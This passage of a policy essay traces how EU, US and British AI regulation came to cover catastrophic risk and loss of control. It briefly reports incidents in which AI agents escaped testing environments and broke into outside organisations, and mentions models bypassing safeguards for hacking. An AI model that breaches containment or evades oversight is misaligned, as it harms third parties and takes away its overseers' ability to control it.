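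Under the final text, every developer of a general-purpose model must document the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Some models pose systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. Their developers must also test them (including by trying to make them misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

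The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations that chips perform. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations a second would pass that threshold in about 29 days. Few models had passed it when negotiators chose it. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and can add a model trained with less computation to the group if it is as capable as the others.

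One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before the binding articles, mentions models that escape human control, copy themselves or train other models. It cites "international approaches" as the source of these concerns, so the wording seems to come more from the diplomacy of 2023 than from anything advisers had put into European texts by 2020.

### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

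The Act defines systemic risk in general terms and relies on a Code of Practice to explain what developers should do about it. The Commission published the code in July 2025. Its safety chapter names four risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- help with cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people
- loss of control, which the code describes as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

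A developer that signs the code must decide in advance how much of each risk it will accept, test its model against those limits, and not proceed if the model exceeds them. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still show in some other way that it complies with the law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter.

This arrangement combines the kind of wording Baum preferred with the kind Stix and Maas preferred, and it is probably the closest thing in the Act to evergreen text. Lawmakers agreed on a broad term, and experts then filled in specific duties that can change without another vote in Parliament. The duties therefore depended heavily on who drafted them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known scientists to have warned of catastrophic risk, led one of the groups that drafted the safety chapter.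 Different drafters might have read "systemic risk" as mainly about disinformation and bias.

### The AI Office's first enforcement actions

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces them, gained its powers only on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models and order changes. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can also restrict a model's sale and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million.

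The powers arrived just after an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the Act through, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company's blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described them in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The office asked how developers stopped people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside testers, and how they monitored a model after release. It also questioned more than thirty companies about copyright,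 so it was not working only on extreme risks.

In October the office began investigating the escapes themselves. It was examining OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack and Anthropic over a model that had broken into three outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). By late November it had asked the companies to list every instance in which a model had breached containment, and to say whether the EU was affected and what they had changed as a result. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* calls these events "loss-of-control incidents".

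In 2020, Moës found the subject politically impossible to raise in Brussels. Six years later, Commission officials were writing to companies about it and von der Leyen was asking for a slower pace, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). The EU had widened its work from near-term concerns to include long-term risk, at least on paper.

The office had so far mostly asked questions, and it may have trouble checking the answers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. Agence Europe had earlier reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised an open letter in which The Future Society and other groups objected that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves.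 They wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, and to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and the removal of models from the market.

### What the digital omnibus delayed

The rules for the most capable models took effect, but the rules against everyday harms were delayed. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. It delayed the rules for high-risk systems, such as those that analyse CVs, evaluate school exams and assess loan applications (Euronews, 2025). Virkkunen had earlier opposed any delay to the Act, according to MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*. The amendments came into force in July 2026, days before the main high-risk duties were due to apply.

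| Part of the Act | Original start | Start after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | February 2025 | Unchanged, with new bans from December 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, including employment, education and policing | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

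The near-term rules were late while the rules on systemic risk were on time, which is almost the reverse of what one would expect from the near-term-first strategy. The AI Office was investigating escaped agents more than a year before a job applicant could rely on the Act's safeguards against a biased hiring program. The "stop" button is also not required until December 2027.

There were practical reasons for the delay, so it does not show that concern about catastrophe pushed bias aside. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, lawmakers wanted the technical standards and other support for companies to be ready first. The high-risk rules also depend on inspectors in 27 countries, and by March 2026 only eight governments had told the Commission which body would be their single point of contact, as 高 noted. The rules on general-purpose models were easier to start because they needed only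 a code and one central office, and they apply to far fewer companies.

The omnibus contained some good news for people concerned with present harms. It banned AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that it also gave companies a wider legal basis for using personal data to detect bias. It gave the AI Office more power over systems built on general-purpose models, according to 1848's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*. Even so, a campaigner who had supported the Act because of discrimination at work would have good reason to feel that the other camp had gained more from it.

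Brown's estimate of five to ten years between revisions looks too long for the AI Act. The Commission proposed to reopen the Act less than sixteen months after it entered into force, before most of its high-risk duties had applied. But lawmakers mainly changed the dates and added bans, and they kept the basic form of the list of high-risk uses and the chapter on general-purpose models. Advisers may not have to wait a decade to correct a mistake in the law, but they cannot count on a new duty taking effect once it has been adopted.

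The evidence for the Brussels effect is mixed. South Korea passed a broad AI law in December 2024 with special duties for "high-impact" uses and for models above a threshold of computing power. This resembles the European design, though that doesn't prove South Korea copied it. The United States hasn't followed the EU's approach. The EU has failed to win over President Trump and is now seeking a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, as Uuk reports from the *Financial Times*. The EU has had more success putting pressure on companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are American, but they have to answer the AI Office's letters because they sell their models in Europe.

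### Why the law widened

The widening has at least three possible causes: the early text, the advocates who were already in Brussels, and the shock of new models.

Judging by the drafts, the early text contributed little to the later rules on general-purpose models. The 2021 proposal had no rules for these models, the governments' first amendment exempted them, and the provisions on systemic risk date from 2023. But having a bill already under negotiation saved a lot of time. The EU took almost four and a half years to get from the white paper to a law in force. The political agreement on general-purpose models came just over a year after the release of ChatGPT, because the negotiators could add a chapter to a bill that already had definitions, fines and majority support. Without that bill, the Commission would have had to start with a consultation in 2023.

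The Future of Life Institute had been urging the EU to cover general-purpose AI since 2021, before ChatGPT was released. OpenAI lobbied against this, telling officials in 2022 that its general-purpose systems were not in themselves high-risk. Governments changed course that year, as one would expect if the advocates had persuaded them, but other people wanted the same thing. If the law exempted large models, the small European firms that built products on them would have to bear the whole legal burden. That gave even a government with no interest in superintelligence enough reason to cover the models. In April 2023 researchers known for their work on present harms, including Timnit Gebru, also called on the EU to regulate general-purpose AI. These groups supported the same policy for different reasons, as Stix and Maas had recommended.

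Lobbying records like these show who asked for a rule, but rarely who changed a negotiator's mind. Participants' accounts are not much better, because advocates often take credit for a success and their opponents often exaggerate the power of a lobby.

The advocates' influence is easier to see after 2024. In June 2026 the European Commission appointed a scientific panel of sixty experts to advise the AI Office and alert it to systemic risks. The Commission lists Moës as vice-chair. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on bridging near-term and long-term concerns, and Stix and Brundage are members. The panel held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October and then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Moës's prediction that officials would turn to people who had got involved early came true in his own case within six years.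 But the panel also includes people, among them Bengio, who qualified through research rather than years of policy work in Brussels.

New models are the most likely explanation for the timing. Parliament wrote its duties for foundation models in the months after ChatGPT's release, and the AI Office began asking about containment after agents had broken out. Britain and the United States also took up catastrophic risk in 2023, without a law like the AI Act under negotiation, which suggests that the shock of new models was enough to get a government's attention. It did not determine how governments would respond, though. A year after ChatGPT's release, France, Germany and Italy still preferred self-regulation.

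On this evidence, the shock was probably the main reason the EU took up the most capable models at all, and the bill already in progress was probably the main reason it could pass binding rules as quickly as it did. The advocates seem to have mattered most for the details, especially the code's naming of loss of control. That is a success for people who followed Moës's advice, though it owes less to wording placed in early documents than he and Brown had hoped, and more to advocates being present when the subject came up.

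### When the first categories are wrong

Path dependence can preserve bad clauses as well as good ones. Critics of early regulation argue that lawmakers who act before they understand a technology will sort it into the wrong categories and then be stuck with them. The AI Act's treatment of research is a good example.

Product-safety law covers what companies sell. A toy maker may test a hundred dangerous prototypes, because testing reveals faults and no child will play with the prototypes. The governments applied similar reasoning to AI in November 2021, when they excluded systems used solely for research and development. The final Act keeps that exclusion for scientific research and also excludes research, testing and development done before a system or model goes on the market.

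Testing a highly capable agent, however, may itself be dangerous. The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents both happened during testing, and Constantin reports that lawyers think the exemption puts such testing outside the Act. If they are right, the EU can regulate the most capable models once they are on sale but has much less power over them in the laboratory, where loss of control may well begin. The exemption, one of the passages lawmakers copied forward most faithfully, would also have narrowed the law.

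Virkkunen disagrees and considers the existing rules perfectly adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). There is a reasonable argument for her view. The Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a recital describes this as work that continues throughout a model's life. If a company is already selling a model, an accident while testing it would seem to give the regulator evidence about those risks. The argument is weaker for a model that nobody outside the company has used.

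The 2021 draft exempted general-purpose AI and research, and lawmakers removed only the first exemption. By the end of 2022, many governments could see that leaving out general-purpose AI made no sense, and they could still change the bill. The research exemption didn't get similar attention until a laboratory accident in 2026, two years after the Act had passed. Lawmakers would now have to amend the Act again to remove it. In the meantime, the AI Office has to argue that its existing powers cover what companies do before release.

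## How existing government mandates are applied to new risks

When ChatGPT appeared, the EU already had an AI bill to which it could add rules on the most capable models. The United States had no comparable federal bill, so American officials who worried about advanced AI looked for powers in laws that Congress had passed for other reasons. Mandate mapping means working out which existing legal powers could apply to a risk that lawmakers did not have in mind when they created those powers. Widening, the last step of the near-term-first strategy, depends on this mapping.

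### The Defense Production Act in five questions

To map a mandate, a lawyer can ask five questions about each power:

1. What purpose did the legislature state?
2. What event or finding triggers the power?
3. Whom does it cover?
4. What may the agency demand or forbid?
5. Would a court accept the new use?

The wording of the law answers most of the first four. The fifth calls for a prediction about judges.

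In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order on AI that relied on the Defense Production Act to make developers report on their most powerful models. Congress passed the Act during the Korean War to give the president some control over defence industries, and section 705 lets the government collect information from companies.

The purpose of the Defense Production Act is "national defense", which Congress has repeatedly redefined. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), a survey for the Institute for Law & AI, notes that the term now includes homeland security, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. The US government has used the Act to keep gas flowing to California during an electricity crisis and to order face masks during the COVID-19 pandemic. This purpose easily covers an AI model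 that could help someone attack a power grid, but not a biased hiring program.

To require information under Section 705, the president only has to judge that it is necessary or appropriate for administering the Act. Critics objected to Biden's order on the grounds that AI was not a national emergency, an argument Bullock and colleagues considered legally dubious.

The power covers any person or company. Biden's order applied it to developers of "dual-use foundation models", which it defined as broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security, public health or safety. One example it gave was a model that could escape human control through deception. The order provisionally covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and set a much lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

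Under section 705, officials can demand reports and records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. In his order, Biden asked for the results of safety tests and details of how companies protected their model weights. But section 705 only lets officials gather information, so if a company had reported that its model deceived its testers, they would have needed another power to stop the model's release.

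No company had challenged the reporting duty by the time of the survey in July 2024, so nobody knows whether a court would have accepted it. Bullock and colleagues thought the public arguments against it were weak, but they saw two unusual features in Biden's use of section 705. The government had mostly used it for one-off surveys of particular industries, whereas Biden wanted reports "on an ongoing basis". He was also using it aggressively in peacetime. In 1992, President George H. W. Bush had objected even to peacetime surveys as an intrusion on business owners.

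The duty ended without a lawsuit. The Commerce Department had begun collecting information by late January 2024 and proposed a formal rule that September, but it had not completed the rule when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) recounts that he revoked Biden's order within hours. By then, the Korean War statute had covered loss of control for less than fifteen months. Section 705 remained law, but the new president did not want to use it this way.

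### Two surveys with different starting points

Bullock and colleagues compared existing government powers with an ambitious standard of full oversight. Under that standard, the government could track and license both the chips for the most capable models and the creation of those models, and could license the models' release. They then ranked the laws that might contribute, from most to least useful.

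| Power | What it could contribute | Likelihood of use, as judged in July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Reports from developers, priority for some contracts, antitrust protection for safety agreements between companies | Already in use, and reasonably likely to be used further |
| Export controls | Licences for sending chips, software or data to foreigners | Already in use, and likely to be used further |
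| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Conditions on dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency | Already in use, and may be used further |
| Conditions on federal funding | Safety terms in government contracts, and perhaps in grants | Reasonably likely |
| Consumer protection powers of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Cases against unfair or deceptive practices, compulsory studies of an industry | Unlikely for licensing, possible for tracking |

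Some existing powers are broad, and officials could use several of them quickly. Antitrust protection, for example, could let rival companies agree to slow their largest training runs without fear of prosecution. Other laws have a weaker connection to AI. The Atomic Energy Act restricts data on nuclear weapon design. A very capable model might work out such data from public sources, but its developer could say that it had no reason to expect this.

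In their survey, Bullock and colleagues concluded that existing powers could not provide full oversight. Each power in the table leaves a large gap. For example, export controls apply only where there is a foreign connection, and a company can avoid conditions on federal money by refusing the money. They also thought a president should not normally create a licensing system for such an important technology without Congress.

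The ranking fits poorly with the near-term-first strategy, because the four powers ranked most useful come from defence, foreign trade and government spending. The FTC, whose ordinary work is closest to near-term concerns of any agency in the table, came fifth.

The FTC has stretched its mandate before, using its general power over "unfair" practices to bring a series of cases over poor data security. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Most of the cases ended in settlements that required better security and outside audits, and in several data cases companies had to delete models built with illegally collected data. Bullock and colleagues suggested that the FTC could treat careless AI development in the same way. But they saw little sign that it wanted to, and cited commentators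 who thought the unfairness test an "awkward tool" for dangers such as weapons development. An adviser who had spent ten years helping the FTC with deceptive chatbots would have valuable experience, but the agency would not have the right powers to deal with a loss of control over AI.

A second survey from the same month, *Governing AI with Existing Authorities* (Corrigan, Daniels et al., 2024), is more optimistic. Written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), it argues that relying on existing agencies is the most effective approach in most sectors, at least in the near term. A new AI agency would take years to fund and staff. The paper also argues that teaching aviation experts about AI would be easier than teaching AI experts about every industry that uses it.

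Under CSET's method, a researcher picks an industry and a use of AI within it, finds the agency and office responsible, lists that office's powers and then looks for gaps. Corrigan and colleagues tried this on commercial aviation. They found that the Federal Aviation Administration could generally regulate AI in air traffic control and on board aircraft, although it would have to update its procedures for checking software, licensing pilots and much else. It would also need more people who understood AI and better ways to test it.

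They acknowledged that some chatbots "may not fall neatly under the jurisdiction of any particular agency". This exception takes up little space in a survey of industries, but it covers the models people most fear losing control of. The aviation regulator can refuse to certify an autopilot that relies on a general-purpose model, but it has no obvious power to make the model's developer test for deception before training a larger model.

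The two surveys therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. CSET's method suits harms within an industry, which include most near-term concerns, and CSET accepted that general-purpose systems might need new powers. Agencies have been slow to do even the easier task of checking how their existing powers apply to industry-specific harms. In 2019 Trump asked regulators to review their powers over AI, and the Department of Health and Human Services was one of the few that responded. It found many laws that don't mention AI but could apply to it.

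### Export controls on two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the second power in the table had a much larger effect than the first ever had. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department restricting its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own staff, could not use them without a licence, inside or outside the United States. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

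The government feared that people could bypass the models' safeguards and use the models for hacking. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had demonstrated the problem and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two provisions as the letter's legal basis. One, from 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the department inform a company that it needs a licence because an export might end up with military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia. These "is informed" letters are common in the chip trade, and they take effect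 immediately, without public consultation. This one used a rule about certain countries' military intelligence services to restrict every foreigner in the world, a breadth that had no precedent, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

It was also doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, because the user only sends a question and receives an answer while the weights stay on the company's servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department had advised that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests the department did not already have that power.

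Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the risk of distillation would not have been a convincing reply from the department. A foreign company could use distillation to copy a model's abilities, by asking the model a vast number of questions and training another model on the answers. But export rules don't treat showing a foreigner a finished program as a release of its source code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the code from the program.

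Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order went beyond what the statutes allow (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). The government lifted the controls a week later, which removed most of the reason for the case. Both models were available again by 1 July, less than three weeks after the order (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, 2026).

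The episode shows how quickly an old power can take effect. Two of the world's most capable models disappeared from the market in an evening, under rules that the government had developed mainly for goods and technical data. But the power was far too blunt, because the government was worried about hacking and its order stopped people from using the models for anything. Rozenshtein pointed out that a control on foreign employees might exclude some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem. Lawfare reported that the Japanese company Sakana advertised its own model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and expected the loss of trust abroad to be hard to repair.

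Because export controls fitted the case so badly, outsiders could not easily tell whether the government was protecting the public or punishing a company. In February and March the administration had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and banned defence contractors from dealing with it. A judge later described the official record behind those actions as "slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The government reportedly had no plans to put the same export controls on other companies' models with similar abilities. S&P Global (2026) reported that the official in charge of export controls told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to.

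Other companies noticed the letter, and two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argued that the threat of export controls had made a supposedly voluntary scheme compulsory in practice. So existing powers can produce something like the licensing that Bullock and colleagues thought would need a new law, but they have not produced published rules. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the government's framework was still secret in October.

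### State attorneys general

American attorneys general have applied their states' existing consumer and privacy laws to AI without waiting for Congress. In 2024 Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion to settle claims that it had collected people's facial data without consent, in breach of a 2009 state law. That September Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals a tool for summarising patients' records. The state alleged that the company had made misleading claims about how rarely its AI made things up. In 2025 the student lender Earnest paid Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations that included unfair AI-based lending decisions.

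The attorneys general could apply existing laws to these cases with little reinterpretation because they could point to a false claim or an injured customer, and it made little difference that the company had used AI. The same laws would be hard to apply to a dangerous model before its release, because the model would have no customers who could be misled or injured.

Charity law came closer to addressing catastrophic risk. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise the use of charitable assets, so they had a say when the company wanted to restructure. In October 2025 they allowed the restructuring after OpenAI made safety commitments, including that a committee of the non-profit would keep the power to halt a model's release. The attorneys general had this influence only because OpenAI's founders had set it up as a non-profit, and they could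 not have used it on Google.

### How a smog law came to cover the climate

The US Clean Air Act is a well-known example of a mandate that grew to cover a global danger, climate change. Congress wrote the modern Act in 1970, mainly to deal with visible pollution such as smog and soot. The Act required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set standards for any air pollutant from new vehicles that contributes to pollution which, in wording adopted in 1977, "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". The Act defines "air pollutant" to cover almost any substance that enters the air, and "welfare" to include effects on weather and climate.

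In 1999 a group of environmental and other organisations asked the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from cars under this provision. The agency refused in 2003, saying that the Act gave it no power over climate change and that using such a power would be unwise anyway. Massachusetts and other states took the case to the Supreme Court, which ruled against the EPA 5–4 in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). The majority held that greenhouse gases easily fit the definition. It also held that the EPA could decline to act only for reasons connected with the Act, such as a finding that the gases did no harm, and not because it preferred another policy.

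The majority thought that Congress had used broad language on purpose, so that new science would not make the law obsolete. Baum and Brown hoped evergreen text would have this effect. But the wording was not enough on its own. The Act also required the EPA to set standards once it found a danger, and it let outsiders sue if the agency refused to act. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act contains no such duty, so nobody could have forced Trump to keep collecting safety reports from AI companies.

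The process was slow even with a Supreme Court ruling. In December 2007 EPA staff emailed a draft finding to the White House, where officials declined to open it. The Obama administration issued the endangerment finding in December 2009. It concluded that six greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, and a federal appeals court upheld it in 2012, as the National Law Review recounts. The first standards for cars came in 2010, more than ten years after the petition. People who expect loss of control within five years cannot rely on a route this slow.

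Some parts of the Act were easier to apply to greenhouse gases than others. It required permits for factories and other sites that emitted more than 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year. These thresholds are high for soot but very low for carbon dioxide, since even an office building or a school can emit that much. The EPA estimated that applying them to greenhouse gases would have increased applications for one kind of permit from about 800 a year to nearly 82,000. The agency tried to raise the threshold to as much as 100,000 tons. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that it could not rewrite a number in a statute, although it could regulate greenhouse gases from large sites that already needed permits for other pollutants. A fixed number in an AI law could go out of date in the same way, which is a good reason to let the European Commission change the EU's computing threshold.

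The EPA reached another limit with power stations. In 2015 it adopted a plan that would have shifted electricity generation from coal to gas and renewables, cutting coal's share from 38 per cent in 2014 to 27 per cent by 2030. The EPA read the phrase "best system of emission reduction" in the Clean Air Act as including the whole electricity grid. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court rejected that reading by six votes to three. The EPA could still regulate greenhouse gases from power stations, but it could not use that phrase to decide how the country generates its electricity.

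### The repeal of the endangerment finding

The EPA repealed the endangerment finding and all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles on 12 February 2026 (Jones Day, *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding*, 2026). The repeal took effect on 20 April (Chemnick, *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts*, 2026).

Harvard EELP, an environmental law programme, lists the EPA's reasons for the repeal. The agency now says that the Act covers only pollutants with immediate and direct local or regional effects, that emissions from new American vehicles are too small to endanger anyone, and that regulating them is costly and futile. When it proposed the repeal in August 2025, it also argued that climate science was too uncertain, but EELP does not list this among the reasons for the final rule.

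The EPA's first reason, that the Act doesn't cover greenhouse gases, matters most for the future. If the courts agree, no future president could regulate those gases under the Act without help from Congress. Had the EPA said only that the evidence had changed, a later administration could review the evidence and restore the finding. In E&E News' *EPA invites Supreme Court to upend major climate precedent*, the legal scholar Ann Carlson called the repeal a "frontal assault" on the 2007 ruling.

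Twenty-four states and many other groups have sued, but the finding is not in force while the case proceeds. By mid-August the appeals court had still not set a timetable for the main arguments, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a blog that opposes climate regulation. Harvard EELP expects the dispute to reach the Supreme Court (*Eliminating the Foundation*, 2026).

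Still, the finding lasted sixteen years, while the reporting duty for AI companies lasted less than fifteen months. To remove the finding, the EPA had to publish a proposal, take comments, give legal reasons and then defend them in court, whereas Trump ended the AI duty by signing an order. A mandate is more likely to survive a change of government as a formal rule under a law that requires action than as an executive order under a law that merely permits it.

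### What the courts now allow

A majority of the Supreme Court first used the name "major questions doctrine" in *West Virginia v. EPA*. Under this doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance must show that Congress clearly gave it that power, and a plausible reading of vague words is not enough. Judges are especially suspicious when an agency finds a large new power in an old, little-used provision, or when Congress has considered granting the same power but has not done so.

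Mandate mapping often involves finding new powers in existing law. A demand for test results from a few AI companies might be modest enough to survive a court challenge. A national licensing system based on the Defense Production Act would be much more vulnerable. The claim that all remote use of American software is an export would affect a whole industry, and Congress has been considering a bill on that question. The government could answer that export controls concern national security, where judges usually give the president more freedom.

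Courts can limit that freedom. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the sweeping tariffs Trump had imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the third power in the survey's ranking. Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, describes the decision as fractured and the future of the major questions doctrine as far from settled. Lower courts were already struggling with the doctrine. Jacobi and Monast (2024), in *Major Floodgates*, call it "indeterminate" and describe a flood of cases. An official who wants to use an old law on AI therefore can't be sure which uses a court will consider major.

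Publicly available models are harder to restrict because export rules generally exempt software that anyone can obtain. In the 1990s, courts also struck down controls on publishing encryption code because they violated freedom of speech. Bullock and colleagues thought the government might have a stronger case for restricting the publication of model weights, because people cannot read weights as they can read code. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that the Court's rulings leave only a narrow path for federal regulation of such models.

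Under *Chevron*, a 1984 ruling on the Clean Air Act, judges accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous law if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this practice in June 2024, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*. Judges now decide for themselves what a law means, although they may still find an agency's reasoning persuasive and must respect any discretion that Congress clearly gave the agency. Section 705 is fairly safe from this change because it lets the president judge what information is necessary. An FTC claim that careless AI training is an "unfair" practice would get less deference from judges than before the ruling.

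The change also makes it harder for a new administration to reverse an agency's interpretation of a law. Under *Chevron*, an agency could sometimes replace one reasonable reading with another after an election. The EPA now has to convince judges that its narrow reading of the Clean Air Act is the best one, even though the Supreme Court read the same words broadly in 2007.

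## Which route brought catastrophic risk into government: Britain, the United States and China

An existing legal power helps against catastrophic risk only if officials want to use it for that purpose. Governments in Britain, the United States and China first dealt with AI's present effects, such as bias, loss of privacy and the content people see online. By 2025, officials in all three countries had also written about losing control of AI. If concern widens as the near-term-first strategy supposes, the people and institutions that handled the present effects should have played a large part in getting governments to take up loss of control.

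### Britain before ChatGPT

British politicians' first concern about AI was bias, which a House of Commons committee raised in 2016, though it wanted more study before any regulation. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recounts that the House of Lords' AI committee discussed superintelligence in 2018 but decided that the real risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". The Lords also proposed holding a global summit on AI ethics in London by the end of 2019.

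In 2018 the British government set up the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to promote responsible uses of AI. Two years later the regulators for communications, competition, privacy and finance formed a forum to coordinate their digital work. Otherwise, ministers left each regulator to deal with AI in its own field.

The best evidence for widening in Britain is the *National AI Strategy* of September 2021, in which the government said it took the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. It told the Office for AI, which was in charge of the whole strategy, to coordinate an assessment of long-term risks across government, and promised to work with security officials and leading researchers on preventing catastrophes. ChatGPT was released fourteen months later, so it cannot explain these commitments. An office that mostly worked on adoption, standards and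 ethics had taken on catastrophic risk as well, though the strategy doesn't record who persuaded ministers to include it.

Little seems to have followed. In July 2022 the government asked regulators to focus on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks". In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, it called specific regulation of large language models "premature". That spring it announced £100 million for a taskforce on such models, mainly to give Britain its own capability and to encourage people to use them.

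### How the British taskforce changed its purpose

The taskforce's job changed within three months. In a March open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked developers for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor, signed the letter. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement.

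The same three executives visited Prime Minister Rishi Sunak in May. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), they talked politely about the economy until Sunak surprised them by asking about the risks and why they had signed such a worrying declaration. They promised him that British officials could test their models before release. In June he announced a summit on AI safety, appointed Hogarth to lead the taskforce and shifted its focus to safety research.

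Hogarth inherited very few people who could do this research from the government's earlier work on AI. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) described a department of about 1,500 civil servants with one researcher experienced in frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. That researcher had three years of experience, and eleven weeks later the team had more than fifty years of experience between them. Some recruits came from companies, and others from Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human Compatible AI, which work on the dangers of advanced systems. The advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

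The taskforce also addressed present concerns by bringing in the Collective Intelligence Project to design tests of AI's social effects. But its organisational model was the COVID-19 vaccine taskforce, and Hogarth called it "a start-up inside government". Britain's technical work on catastrophic risk therefore began largely separately from the earlier institutions. They contributed less, though the company heads revived the Lords' idea of a summit, with a new subject.

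The evidence for direct advocacy is strongest in Britain. In October, Sunak warned that humanity could "lose control of AI completely" and quoted the extinction statement (*UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's Speech on AI*). Better models also mattered, since GPT-4 had come out in March and few people would have read the letters without ChatGPT. But ministers already knew about ChatGPT when they wrote the March white paper, and they changed course only after well-known scientists and executives had warned them of the dangers. At a Royal Society event shortly before the speech, some experts complained that talk of existential risk was drawing attention away from harms already happening, Computer Weekly reported.

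### From the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute

Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to minimise "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). They tested whether models could help people carry out biological, chemical or cyber attacks, and whether a model could escape its creators' control.

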